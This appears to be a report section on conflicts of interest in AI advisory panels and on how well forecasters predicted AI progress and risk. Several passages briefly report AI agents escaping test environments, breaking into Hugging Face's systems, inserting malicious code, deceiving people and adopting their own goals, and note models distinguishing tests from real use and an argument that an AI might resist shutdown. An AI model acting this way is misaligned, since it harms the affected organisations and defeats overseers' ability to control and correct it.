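In 2007 Congress limited how many committee members with financial conflicts the FDA could allow to take part. Until then, between 70% and 90% of the meetings in Golec and Cooper's data included at least one such member. That share fell to 29% in 2008 and 3% in 2010.

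The change did not have the effect its supporters wanted. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) reports that members' average expertise fell sharply, that votes for approval became more common, and that expertise was more strongly related to how members voted than financial ties were. Perhaps specialists see more faults in a company's evidence. But the paper compares earlier and later years, so a change in the drugs that reached the committees might account for some of the difference.

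A government can also choose advisers whose opinions it likes. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a publication critical of the FDA, reports that the agency's leaders have handpicked expert panels outside the normal committee process. It says the FDA can use such panels to advance decisions it has already made, such as removing a prominent safety warning from menopause hormone products. The accusation is plausible, but nobody knows what a regular committee would have recommended.

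The effect of political appointment is hard to measure because a minister who appoints people with known views does not need to pressure them afterwards, so there may be no altered report or changed vote to find. If the White House removed Collin Burns from the US AI centre for having worked at Anthropic, the effect on the centre's advice cannot be known, because Burns never gave any. The drug committees are unusual because they recorded thousands of votes both before and after a rule change.

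### Ties on the UN panel

Four of the UN panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large US technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article. They work at Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. Several others on the UN's list have ties to other businesses, including a co-founder of Multiverse Computing and the Sberbank executive to whom Ukraine objected. The list shows no member with a post at OpenAI or Anthropic.

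A job is a closer tie than most of those in the drug studies. FDA committees usually have an industry member who joins the discussion but cannot vote, whereas the UN's four company employees are full members. The drug research therefore doesn't directly estimate how much their jobs might affect their judgement, though the result for ties to a single company is concerning.

The four AI company employees would probably have little effect on the panel's average opinion. Suppose the other 36 members put the risk of a serious incident at 10%, and the four, wanting to reassure people, put it at 5%. The average would fall only to 9.5%. If half the panel worked for AI companies and leaned the same way, it would fall to 7.5%. This arithmetic doesn't apply if one of the four drafts the relevant chapter or persuades other members.

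A panel can also have financial ties through its donors. The governments of Germany, Japan and Spain fund the UN panel, along with the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from the technology sector. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, complain that the panel's July report named these donors but did not give amounts or conditions, or declare members' interests. They add that these omissions are not evidence of improper influence. They also disclose that Dignum served on the UN advisory group that proposed the panel, and the editors of the website that published the article disclose that the site has received Omidyar money.

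A more serious accusation came in September. On the 21st, the panel published a brief on an incident earlier that year in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Four days later, Nafeez Ahmed (2026) alleged in the British news outlet Byline Times that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. His investigation, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, also reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

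The UN's public account of its safeguards is little help in checking the allegation. Its FAQ mentions the disclosure rule but doesn't list any member's interests or explain what happens after a member discloses one. To find out whether a particular donor supports a particular member's work, readers have to rely on journalists or on the member.

The brief was critical of OpenAI. According to the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked, and current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. This is some evidence against the idea that donors bought leniency. But a donor may invest in an AI company and also fund research into its dangers, so the direction of donors' influence is not obvious. A panel that depended on such donors might be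 too lenient towards the companies or too ready to predict a catastrophe.

Governments have less direct control over the UN panel's text than over the IPCC's summaries for policymakers, which they approve line by line. The UN says it does not review or approve the panel's findings. However, the resolution that created the panel did not settle the panel's working rules, including any detailed policy on conflicts of interest. At the IPCC, a meeting of all member governments decides such rules.

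### What insiders know

The main argument for including company employees is that they know things outsiders don't, such as how models behave during training, which safeguards failed and which results were never published. An employee of the right company might have known, for instance, that AI had already matched the virologists in the Forecasting Research Institute's study.

It is less certain how much of this knowledge a panel would receive. Employees usually owe their company confidentiality, and according to the Council on Foreign Relations article, some of the companies have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff. An employee who can't reveal a result may still be able to warn other panel members that an assumption looks wrong. A former employee may speak more freely, but their knowledge goes out of date, and they may still own shares in the company.

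The FDA's experience suggests that banning advisers with financial conflicts would make it harder to find experts. A study for the agency found that members with more expertise were more likely to need permission to take part despite a conflict, and that many comparable replacements would have needed it too or were unavailable. After the 2007 law, the head of the FDA's drug centre said it was hard to fill vacancies with experienced people. Before the law, one committee had considered the heart risks of a diabetes drug without a cardiologist, partly because its only cardiologist had a conflict.

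Others think the FDA could have looked harder for advisers without conflicts of interest. Lurie and colleagues point out that seven of the 16 committees they studied kept the rate of conflicts at or below 20%. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, also recommended better recruitment.

The EU filled every place on its panel despite banning current company ties, so the ban left enough candidates. Without the Commission's ratings of applicants, outsiders cannot tell whether the ban excluded much better candidates. The *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, would go further by limiting membership to experts with no direct ties to industry or government. That would rule out staff of AI safety institutes, who are among the few people outside the companies to have tested unreleased models.

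Even a panel with no company ties would depend on evidence from companies. Tucker and colleagues observe that the UN report warns about developers assessing their own systems, but then relies heavily on test scores and forecasts from developers or people close to them. Rules about who sits on the panel cannot fix this, but independent testing might.

### Disclosure, recusal and exclusion

Disclosure keeps every expert on the panel and leaves readers to allow for any bias, which they can do only if they see the declarations. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, according to Tucker and colleagues, while the IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential and has a standing committee review them. The IPCC's approach may encourage franker answers, but the public has to trust the committee.

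Experts also tend to disclose only what the rules require. In 2002 the FDA asked members for more detail about the size and type of each tie, and nearly all of them complied. It did not require them to name competitors they had worked for, and the share of competitor ties for which they named the company fell from 54% to 1%. The share of members with conflicts hardly changed.

Financial ties are easier to miss when they run through another organisation. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) covers 234 FDA committee meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of them, at least one patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that received drug company money. At 11%, the money came from the sponsor of the drug under review. Representatives often did not mention the group at the meeting,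 and even when they did, the public had no official way to learn who funded it. The study did not test whether these ties affected votes.

This is the closest parallel to philanthropic funding in AI. If a researcher declares a grant from a foundation, the reader still doesn't know whether the foundation's donor owns part of an AI company. A useful disclosure form would also cover the donor's holdings, at least where the researcher could reasonably find out about them.

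Recusal, in which a member stays out of a particular discussion or vote, suits narrow questions. FDA committee members must normally stay away from meetings that could affect their financial interests, but the agency can make an exception if it needs their expertise enough, according to GAO (2026). Lurie and colleagues found that members were recused in only about 1% of their appearances.

The EU panel could use recusal when it considers an alert about one company's model, and the UN panel could use it for a brief on one company's incident. Someone would still have to decide which ties require recusal. Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, for instance, so a rule that covered only OpenAI's employees would have let a Microsoft employee work on the Hugging Face brief. Recusal is almost useless for an annual report on AI in general, because nearly every chapter affects every company.

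Exclusion is simpler to enforce and easier for the public to understand, but it treats very different ties alike. Pham-Kanter's results suggest that a seat on one company's advisory board deserves more concern than small research grants from five competing companies. At a conference, Kanter argued against both dismissing conflicts and treating every tie as a scandal, according to AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened*. An AI panel could follow the FDA and give company staff seats without votes. The panel would hear what they know, but they could still influence the other members during discussion.

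### Commitments to an idea

Members can also have a stake in a theory. *The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines* quotes a warning that researchers who have built their careers on a theory are likely to resist evidence that their whole field is mistaken. Citing their own work in a guideline may also help them win further funding.

Tucker and colleagues see signs of this at the UN. They think the panel's report concentrates on frontier AI and catastrophic risk at the expense of harms from existing systems, and that this focus matches the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. They don't doubt those members' integrity, but they object that the report never explains how the panel chose its priorities, so readers can't tell whether the panel considered alternatives.

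*How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) also criticises the panel's definition of AI because it avoids mentioning the people who develop and train the models. Salvaggio argues that governments that adopt the definition may overlook those people's responsibility for harm. People could choose such a definition without a financial motive, since it may seem natural to those who study AI as a technical system.

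Excluding everyone with a strong opinion would leave a panel of people who had not thought much about the subject. It is more practical to assess the panel as a whole. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, treat a new committee as provisional until its members have met to discuss their interests, their points of view and any missing expertise. They also consider public comments. *Conflicts of interest among committee members in the National Academies' genetically engineered crop study* reports that the committee added three members around the time of its first meeting, after public comments and two resignations. The Academies then reported no conflicts of interest among the committee's 20 members, a conclusion the article disputes. An AI panel could copy the procedure and ask an outsider to check members' declarations of interests.

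## Who has forecast AI progress and AI risk well?

Most of the evidence on who judges accurately comes from politics, medicine and ecology. Only a few projects have collected forecasts about AI and compared them with what happened. In those projects, superforecasters, AI researchers and prominent experts mostly expected slower progress than occurred, though AI specialists came somewhat closer than superforecasters. Forecasts about the largest risks can't be checked this way yet.

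### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The institute wanted to learn whether people with opposing views could persuade one another, and whether accuracy on short-run questions correlated with any particular view of the long run.

The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, about 30 of whom specialised in AI. (Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, gives the first two numbers the other way round. But 88 superforecasters answered the question about AI and extinction, so there must have been more than 80.)

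Everyone first forecast alone. The organisers then put the superforecasters into online groups of their own and the experts into online groups by field. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they later merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the merged groups debated the questions and forecast again.

The institute gave participants incentives to try hard. For dates after 2030, it used reciprocal scoring, which rewarded them for predicting what other experts and superforecasters would say. It also gave prizes for good written explanations.

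### The scores three years later

By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. These 38 concerned AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, about the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles on a bell curve, which chance could easily explain.

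Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant, at about the 3rd percentile. This fits the earlier evidence on credentials.

But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

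Combining forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing between the groups. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, equivalent to moving from the 50th percentile to the 84th. Even so, there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat the trend. Advisers might therefore do well to plot the trend before giving their own opinions. They also face competition from AI systems. In summer 2026, ten professional forecasters had no statistically significant lead over a team of the ten best systems (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

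### Four surprises about AI

The two groups tied overall but differed on the questions that matter most here, the four resolved questions about how well AI would do on a test or in a competition. Both groups underestimated AI's performance on all four, and the superforecasters did so by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure ÷ superforecasters' |
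|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

For the Olympiad, the superforecasters' Brier score is (1 − 0.023)², or 0.95, and the experts' is (1 − 0.086)², or 0.84. Both are far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%. The experts gave the event nearly four times the probability, but their score is only about an eighth lower, because small probabilities all get similar Brier scores when the event happens. In a plain average over 38 questions, a gap of 0.12 on one of them would change the result by about 0.003. Two groups can therefore tie overall even if AI progress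 clearly surprised one more than the other.

The four outcomes in the table favour the AI experts, but they do not establish that experts are the better forecasters of AI. The last column shows how strongly each outcome favours them. Multiplying the ratios gives about 65 to 1, but that is correct only if the outcomes are independent, and they are not. Language models improved faster than either group expected, which raised the scores on all three tests and probably helped at the Olympiad too. If the four results amount to a single observation, the evidence favours the experts by only about 2 to 1 or 4 to 1. A group that simply expected more change of every kind would have looked just as good on these outcomes.

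The climate questions suggest that this may be part of the explanation. Both groups expected green technology to develop faster than it did, but the superforecasters were closer. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. On these questions the superforecasters expected less change than the experts, which made them more accurate about climate technology but less accurate about AI.

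An earlier experiment produced a similar pattern. Between 2021 and 2023, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI scores on tests such as MATH. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress, and superforecasters at the company Hypermind were the least accurate. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, were the best calibrated. In the second year, machine-learning researchers improved, while the superforecasters still underestimated progress. This makes the experts' advantage more credible, but the experiment overlapped with the tournament in time and shared at least one test with it, so both results partly reflect the same unexpectedly fast progress.

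### Accuracy and beliefs about extinction

The two groups disagreed much more about catastrophe than about test scores. The table gives their median probabilities at the end of the tournament. Catastrophe here means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means a human population below 5,000.

| AI causes | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
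| A catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| A catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved short-run questions with their forecasts for 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants were no more consistently alarmed, or relaxed, than the least accurate quarter, so a government could not use this comparison to decide whose estimates of extinction to believe.

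This is probably the tournament's most important result for anyone selecting advisers. A government that appointed only people with excellent short-run records would still not know whether its panel's estimate of extinction risk was too high or too low. But choosing people this way should not tilt the panel towards either side of the argument, so a minister who did it could not fairly be accused of packing the panel with alarmists or sceptics.

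Short-run skill may still be useful over the long run despite this result. The institute could compare short-run accuracy only with people's beliefs about long-run risk, because the long-run outcomes are not yet known. If the most accurate people were also the best judges of extinction risk, and the true risk lay near the middle of everyone's estimates, the correlation could still be zero. The accuracy scores are also rough, because they come from 38 questions, only some of them about AI. Nearly all the participants were capable people, so the restriction of range described earlier would hide a modest link.

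Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a similar result from a separate survey, in which 421 people forecast AI developments over a single year. Those who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. So even a good record of forecasting AI itself may not show whose long-run expectations are right.

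By contrast, participants who did best on reciprocal scoring, which measures how well people predict others' forecasts, tended to give lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction. The top fifth of superforecasters by this measure put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts, only five people, put it at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the experts.

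A selector who relied on reciprocal scores would therefore have appointed people who were less worried about extinction, without any evidence that they were right. Superforecasters had higher reciprocal scores because they were better than experts at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. They may have predicted each other better because they already knew each other's views.

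### Why debate changed so little

Karger and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, report large disagreements and "minimal convergence of beliefs" despite months of discussion during the tournament. Participants wrote out their reasons, read the other side's and had a financial incentive to persuade, so a lack of opportunity to exchange arguments probably doesn't explain why they still disagreed.

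One of their two main disagreements was whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time. Those who doubted it thought progress might need new breakthroughs, and noted that people had a poor record of predicting advanced AI. Others pointed out that recent progress had been faster than forecast.

The other was whether such a system could kill nearly everyone. Sceptics thought this would be extremely difficult logistically, because millions of people live in remote places and humans would defend themselves. More worried participants listed engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains among the possible means. They added that an AI might want to prevent people from shutting it down, and that it might need to succeed only once.

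The first disagreement does not fully explain the gap between the two groups' risk estimates. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk again, assuming that artificial general intelligence (roughly, cheap AI that can fully replace human labour) arrives by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was still six times as high under this shared assumption.

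This limits what we can learn about risk from recent progress. If the superforecasters accepted that they had been completely wrong about the speed of AI progress, their own answers imply they should raise their risk estimate to about 1%, still half the experts' unconditional estimate. The rest of the gap depends on how dangerous advanced AI would be, and test scores provide little evidence about that.

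The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people from the two sides. The worried group, all of them experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. That seems a better use of a divided panel's time than more debate about 2100, because each side agrees in advance what evidence it will learn from.

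People who disagree about a probability can still agree on what to do. When tournament participants divided an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among threats, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons first in only one survey, where they divided $50 billion on the assumption that nobody was spending anything on these threats yet.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

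The tournament had only about 30 AI experts. The institute's next project is much larger and more like a government panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes inviting the people policymakers would be most inclined to consult: highly cited AI researchers, leading economists, staff of AI companies and researchers at think tanks. When the first results came out in November 2025, 339 experts had taken part, including 12 people from Time magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions.

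The panel receives five or six new questions about once a month. Experts earn up to $2,000 a year for answering, with prizes for accuracy, and superforecasters earn half as much. Experts typically spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, while superforecasters spent 90.

People who accept such invitations may differ from those who don't. About 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, compared with 14% of those invited. Employees of leading AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to under-represented groups to correct for this, and the main results hardly changed.

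Computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy researchers gave similar forecasts on average, but individual forecasts varied widely. A quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less. A small panel's forecast could therefore depend much more on which individuals are chosen than on the balance of professions.

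In the first report, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the question asked experts to predict what the panel's members would say in 2030, rather than how AI would actually progress. The institute corrected the report after readers pointed this out, according to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

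The institute does not seem to have published accuracy scores for the panel. One of its members, Benjamin Todd, has compared some of the forecasts with what happened (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). The following table combines his comparisons with the institute's own figures.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Experts 75% and public 50%, by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
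| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Experts 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5, by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Share of work assisted by generative AI | Most people 4%, by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters $90 billion, by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The second forecast is the most striking because respondents were predicting only about eight months ahead. They answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and AI had nearly reached the predicted level before the survey closed.

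Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks that advances the leaders expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd chose which forecasts to compare and has an interest in this conclusion, having argued in early 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030. Company leaders' statements are also hard to score. For example, Elon Musk wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025, but didn't say how to test this. Still, the errors in the table all go in the same direction. Most forecasters did correctly expect AI to have little effect on employment or economic growth so far.

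Superforecasters may be learning faster than the record from 2021 to 2023 suggested. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, they raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by 2040 by about twice as much as the experts did, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. They now expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, while the experts expect this by 2030. If progress stays fast, the superforecasters could prove more accurate than the experts this time.

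The panel may also allow a better test of whether short-run accuracy is related to beliefs about risk. In its ninth survey, members estimated the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Once enough of their other forecasts have resolved, the institute can repeat its comparison using about ten times as many AI experts.

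### A group that got test scores right

The 421 people in Epoch AI's survey were far less eminent. Most came through a newsletter and social media posts, and of the 73% who had worked on or studied AI, four in five had done so for five years or less. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were nearly exact on two of five tests. On one of these, FrontierMath, they expected 40% and the best model scored 40.7%. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the expert panel, had expected only 32% by the end of 2026.

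These volunteers may have had good judgement, or they may have been enthusiasts who did well because AI advanced quickly that year. Half of them expected AI to surpass humans at everything by 2030. Even so, they underestimated AI's score on a test of hacking skill, expecting 62% when the result was 82%. They also underestimated the combined annualised revenue of three leading AI companies, expecting $16 billion when it reached $30.4 billion.

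The forecasters gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high during 2025, and it did. Many had doubted that a model could give meaningful help to someone with only basic training. The biosecurity experts who expected AI to match virologists only after 2030 had also underestimated what the models could do. These are among the few scored forecasts that bear directly on AI risk, although a company's rating doesn't measure actual harm.

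### Surveys of AI researchers

The longest record comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and October 2023, when 2,778 took part, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). These surveys reach many more researchers than a tournament does, but respondents spend less time on each question and earn nothing for being right.

In 2016, 352 researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a school essay or folding laundry. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged that as a group they had got the overall pace about right. That record is much better than those from the later projects, although the article was published before the fastest progress.

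In the 2023 survey, the median researcher gave about a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, as AlexChalk (2025) notes in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*. That estimate is closer to those of the tournament's AI experts than to those of its superforecasters, but it doesn't show which group is right, because many researchers can share an error. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that a newer survey found more than half of AI researchers favour slowing or stopping frontier development. This is an opinion about policy, so nobody can score it for accuracy.

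### Forecasts about mathematics

Forecasts are easiest to compare with results in mathematics, because almost everyone was asked about it and AI then advanced quickly. In December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers answered another survey in the series. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, until about 2054. Less than two years later, in September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, about 28 years earlier than the researchers' median estimate.

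The expert panel did better but still expected much slower progress than occurred. In summer 2025, its median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve such a problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). The superforecasters' median for 2030 was almost the same. Todd gave 7% for the end of 2027 and now calls that "woefully off".

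One superforecaster, Dan Mayland, gave 40% for 2030. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he says he was influenced most by a remark from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis had said in early 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem, which the press later suggested was Navier–Stokes. Mayland had no inside knowledge and had to decide how far to trust someone with an obvious interest in sounding optimistic. A rival company did so first, but Hassabis's timing was close.

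Forecasters who saw the breakthrough coming will get no credit for it in the official scores, at least at first. Under the panel's rules, a problem counts as solved only when the institute that set it, the Clay Mathematics Institute, says so. The institute waits at least two years after publication, so a solution from September 2026 cannot count before late 2028. Mayland had read this rule and gave only a 2% chance for 2027, which will earn a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0004. Someone who correctly foresaw a solution in 2026 but overlooked the rule and answered 95% would score 0.90, close to the worst possible score. To find out who understood the technology, the organisers would also have needed to ask when a correct proof would first appear.

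## What have the AI advisory bodies judged so far, and can it be scored?

Dan Mayland's 2% forecast will eventually be scored, because the question had a date and a rule for settling it. The AI advisory bodies rarely publish anything that precise. Most of their statements have been right so far, but many were compatible with any outcome.

### Six statements from the International AI Safety Report

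The International AI Safety Report has the longest record of the three international bodies, with full editions in January 2025 and February 2026 and two short updates between them. In the January 2025 edition, published by the UK government, the contributing experts wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". Bengio started the updates because AI was moving too quickly for one report a year. In October, in *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (Bengio, 2025), he warned that AI systems' ability to work alone for longer was creating new challenges in biology, cybersecurity and human oversight. A month later, in *International AI Safety Report 2025: Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025), he wrote that it was often uncertain how well existing measures prevented harm.

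The table sets these three statements, and three from the 2026 edition, beside what had happened by December 2026.

| Statement | Date | What happened | Could it have been wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts disagree about capabilities, risks and safeguards | January 2025 | They still disagreed | Only if they had all agreed |
| Longer independent work by AI creates new challenges in three areas | October 2025 | AI agents escaped their tests and hacked outside organisations | No, because "challenges" has no threshold |
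| It is often uncertain how well safeguards work | November 2025 | Some safeguards failed | No, because it describes a lack of knowledge |
| AI can reliably do some half-hour programming tasks | February 2026 | AI could do three-hour tasks by May | Yes, but it describes the present |
| Progress by 2030 could slow, continue or accelerate | February 2026 | Progress on programming tasks accelerated | No, because it covers every outcome |
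| Risk management will likely fail to prevent some incidents | February 2026 | It failed to prevent several | Barely, because some incidents were almost certain |

The October warning deserves some credit, although nobody can score it. The following summer, AI agents escaped their test environments, inserted malicious code and deceived people, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). These were failures of cybersecurity and oversight, two of the three areas Bengio had named. A minister who had acted on the warning would have been better prepared.

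The half-hour figure is the most precise of the six. Bengio and colleagues reported that it was up from under ten minutes a year earlier, so it had at least tripled. By May 2026, according to Todd's comparison, AI could complete 3.1-hour tasks 80% of the time. If "reliably" means the same success rate, task length had grown about sixfold since the half-hour figure. Even if that figure was already six months old when the report came out, task length grew at a rate of more than tenfold a year.

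So progress accelerated, at least by this measure. Bengio and colleagues had called acceleration plausible and had suggested that AI might speed up AI research, but they had also called it plausible that progress would slow, stop or continue at the same rate. Their statement would have been much more informative with probabilities. If one panel had given acceleration a 30% chance and another had given it 10%, the acceleration would count 3 to 1 in the first panel's favour.

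The last statement in the table came true, but it was easy to predict. AI had already caused incidents, so a well-informed person would have put the chance of more at nearly 100%. If "likely" meant 70%, that estimate was too low.

They were less accurate about how things would go wrong. They warned that models were getting better at telling tests from real use, so that dangerous capabilities "could go undetected before deployment". That may still prove true. But in the best-known incidents of 2026, the agents did the damage during testing, before release, and the warning did not cover that risk.

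The 2026 edition reports numerical probabilities of a sharp acceleration, but these came from outside forecasters, not its authors. Scoring even those would require an agreed measure of AI progress.

Anyone who picks six statements after learning what happened can make a body look wise or foolish. To assess it fairly, an evaluator would list every forward-looking statement in an edition before checking any, and have several people decide separately which came true.

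### The UN panel's first report

The UN panel published its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on 1 July 2026, five months after the General Assembly appointed the panel's members. According to IPS's *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026), the panel's main message was that AI is advancing far faster than governments' capacity to regulate it. In its own summary, the UN emphasises how uncertain governments are when making decisions about AI and how often their sources conflict.

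The first of these claims compares two speeds but gives no measure of either. It seems right, but it is hard to say what evidence would count against it. If the EU fined an AI company next year, one reader could say regulators were catching up, and another could say the fine came too late.

According to Mila, the co-chairs described the report as a common baseline of evidence for all governments, including those of countries that don't develop AI. For that purpose, being accurate and understandable matters more than making predictions.

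The panel came closer to a testable claim in its September brief on the Hugging Face break-in, where it attributed agents' adoption of their own goals partly to current training methods. If that is correct, similar incidents should recur while companies keep using those methods and become rarer when they stop. The panel wrote this after the incident, so it gets no credit for foresight. Its next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in New York in May 2027. If the panel repeated the claim in that report and predicted how many incidents would occur by a given date, researchers could eventually check it.

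### The UK institute's tests

The AI Security Institute's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 is the easiest of these publications to check, because it consists largely of test results. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described it as "putting hard numbers behind a discussion often driven by speculation". Another laboratory with access to the same models could repeat the tests to check the numbers.

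The institute's judgements are harder to check than its measurements. It found that safeguards were improving but that testers could get past them in every system tested, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*. That finding is either true or false for those systems, but extending it to future ones produces a prediction that is almost impossible to refute, because testers who fail to break a safeguard might have succeeded with another week. A useful prediction would include a time limit, for example that a named team will get past the next model's safeguards within 40 hours.

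The same problem affects the judgement that AI systems were "currently unlikely" to copy themselves successfully in the real world. The incidents of 2026 do not settle whether it was right, because an agent that breaks into another company's computers has used some of the skills needed to copy itself but has not necessarily set up a working copy there. If a system did copy itself in 2027, the institute could fairly reply that "currently" meant December 2025.

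The AI Security Institute describes the report as a picture of what frontier systems "can and cannot currently do". The institute has the advantage of being able to update that picture quickly. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*, it responded to Anthropic's Mythos model within six days by publishing tests of hacking ability. A body that repeatedly tests models finds out sooner when an earlier judgement no longer holds, and Kahneman and Klein considered this kind of feedback necessary for skill.

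### The EU panel's special meeting

The EU panel has published the least, because most of its work is for a regulator. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology. According to the European Commission, the panel discussed three subjects:

- incidents in which people lost control of models
- how easily people can monitor what models are doing
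- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems.

Virkkunen said the same day that EU rules could deal with rogue AI systems, according to Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026). But Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questioned whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing.

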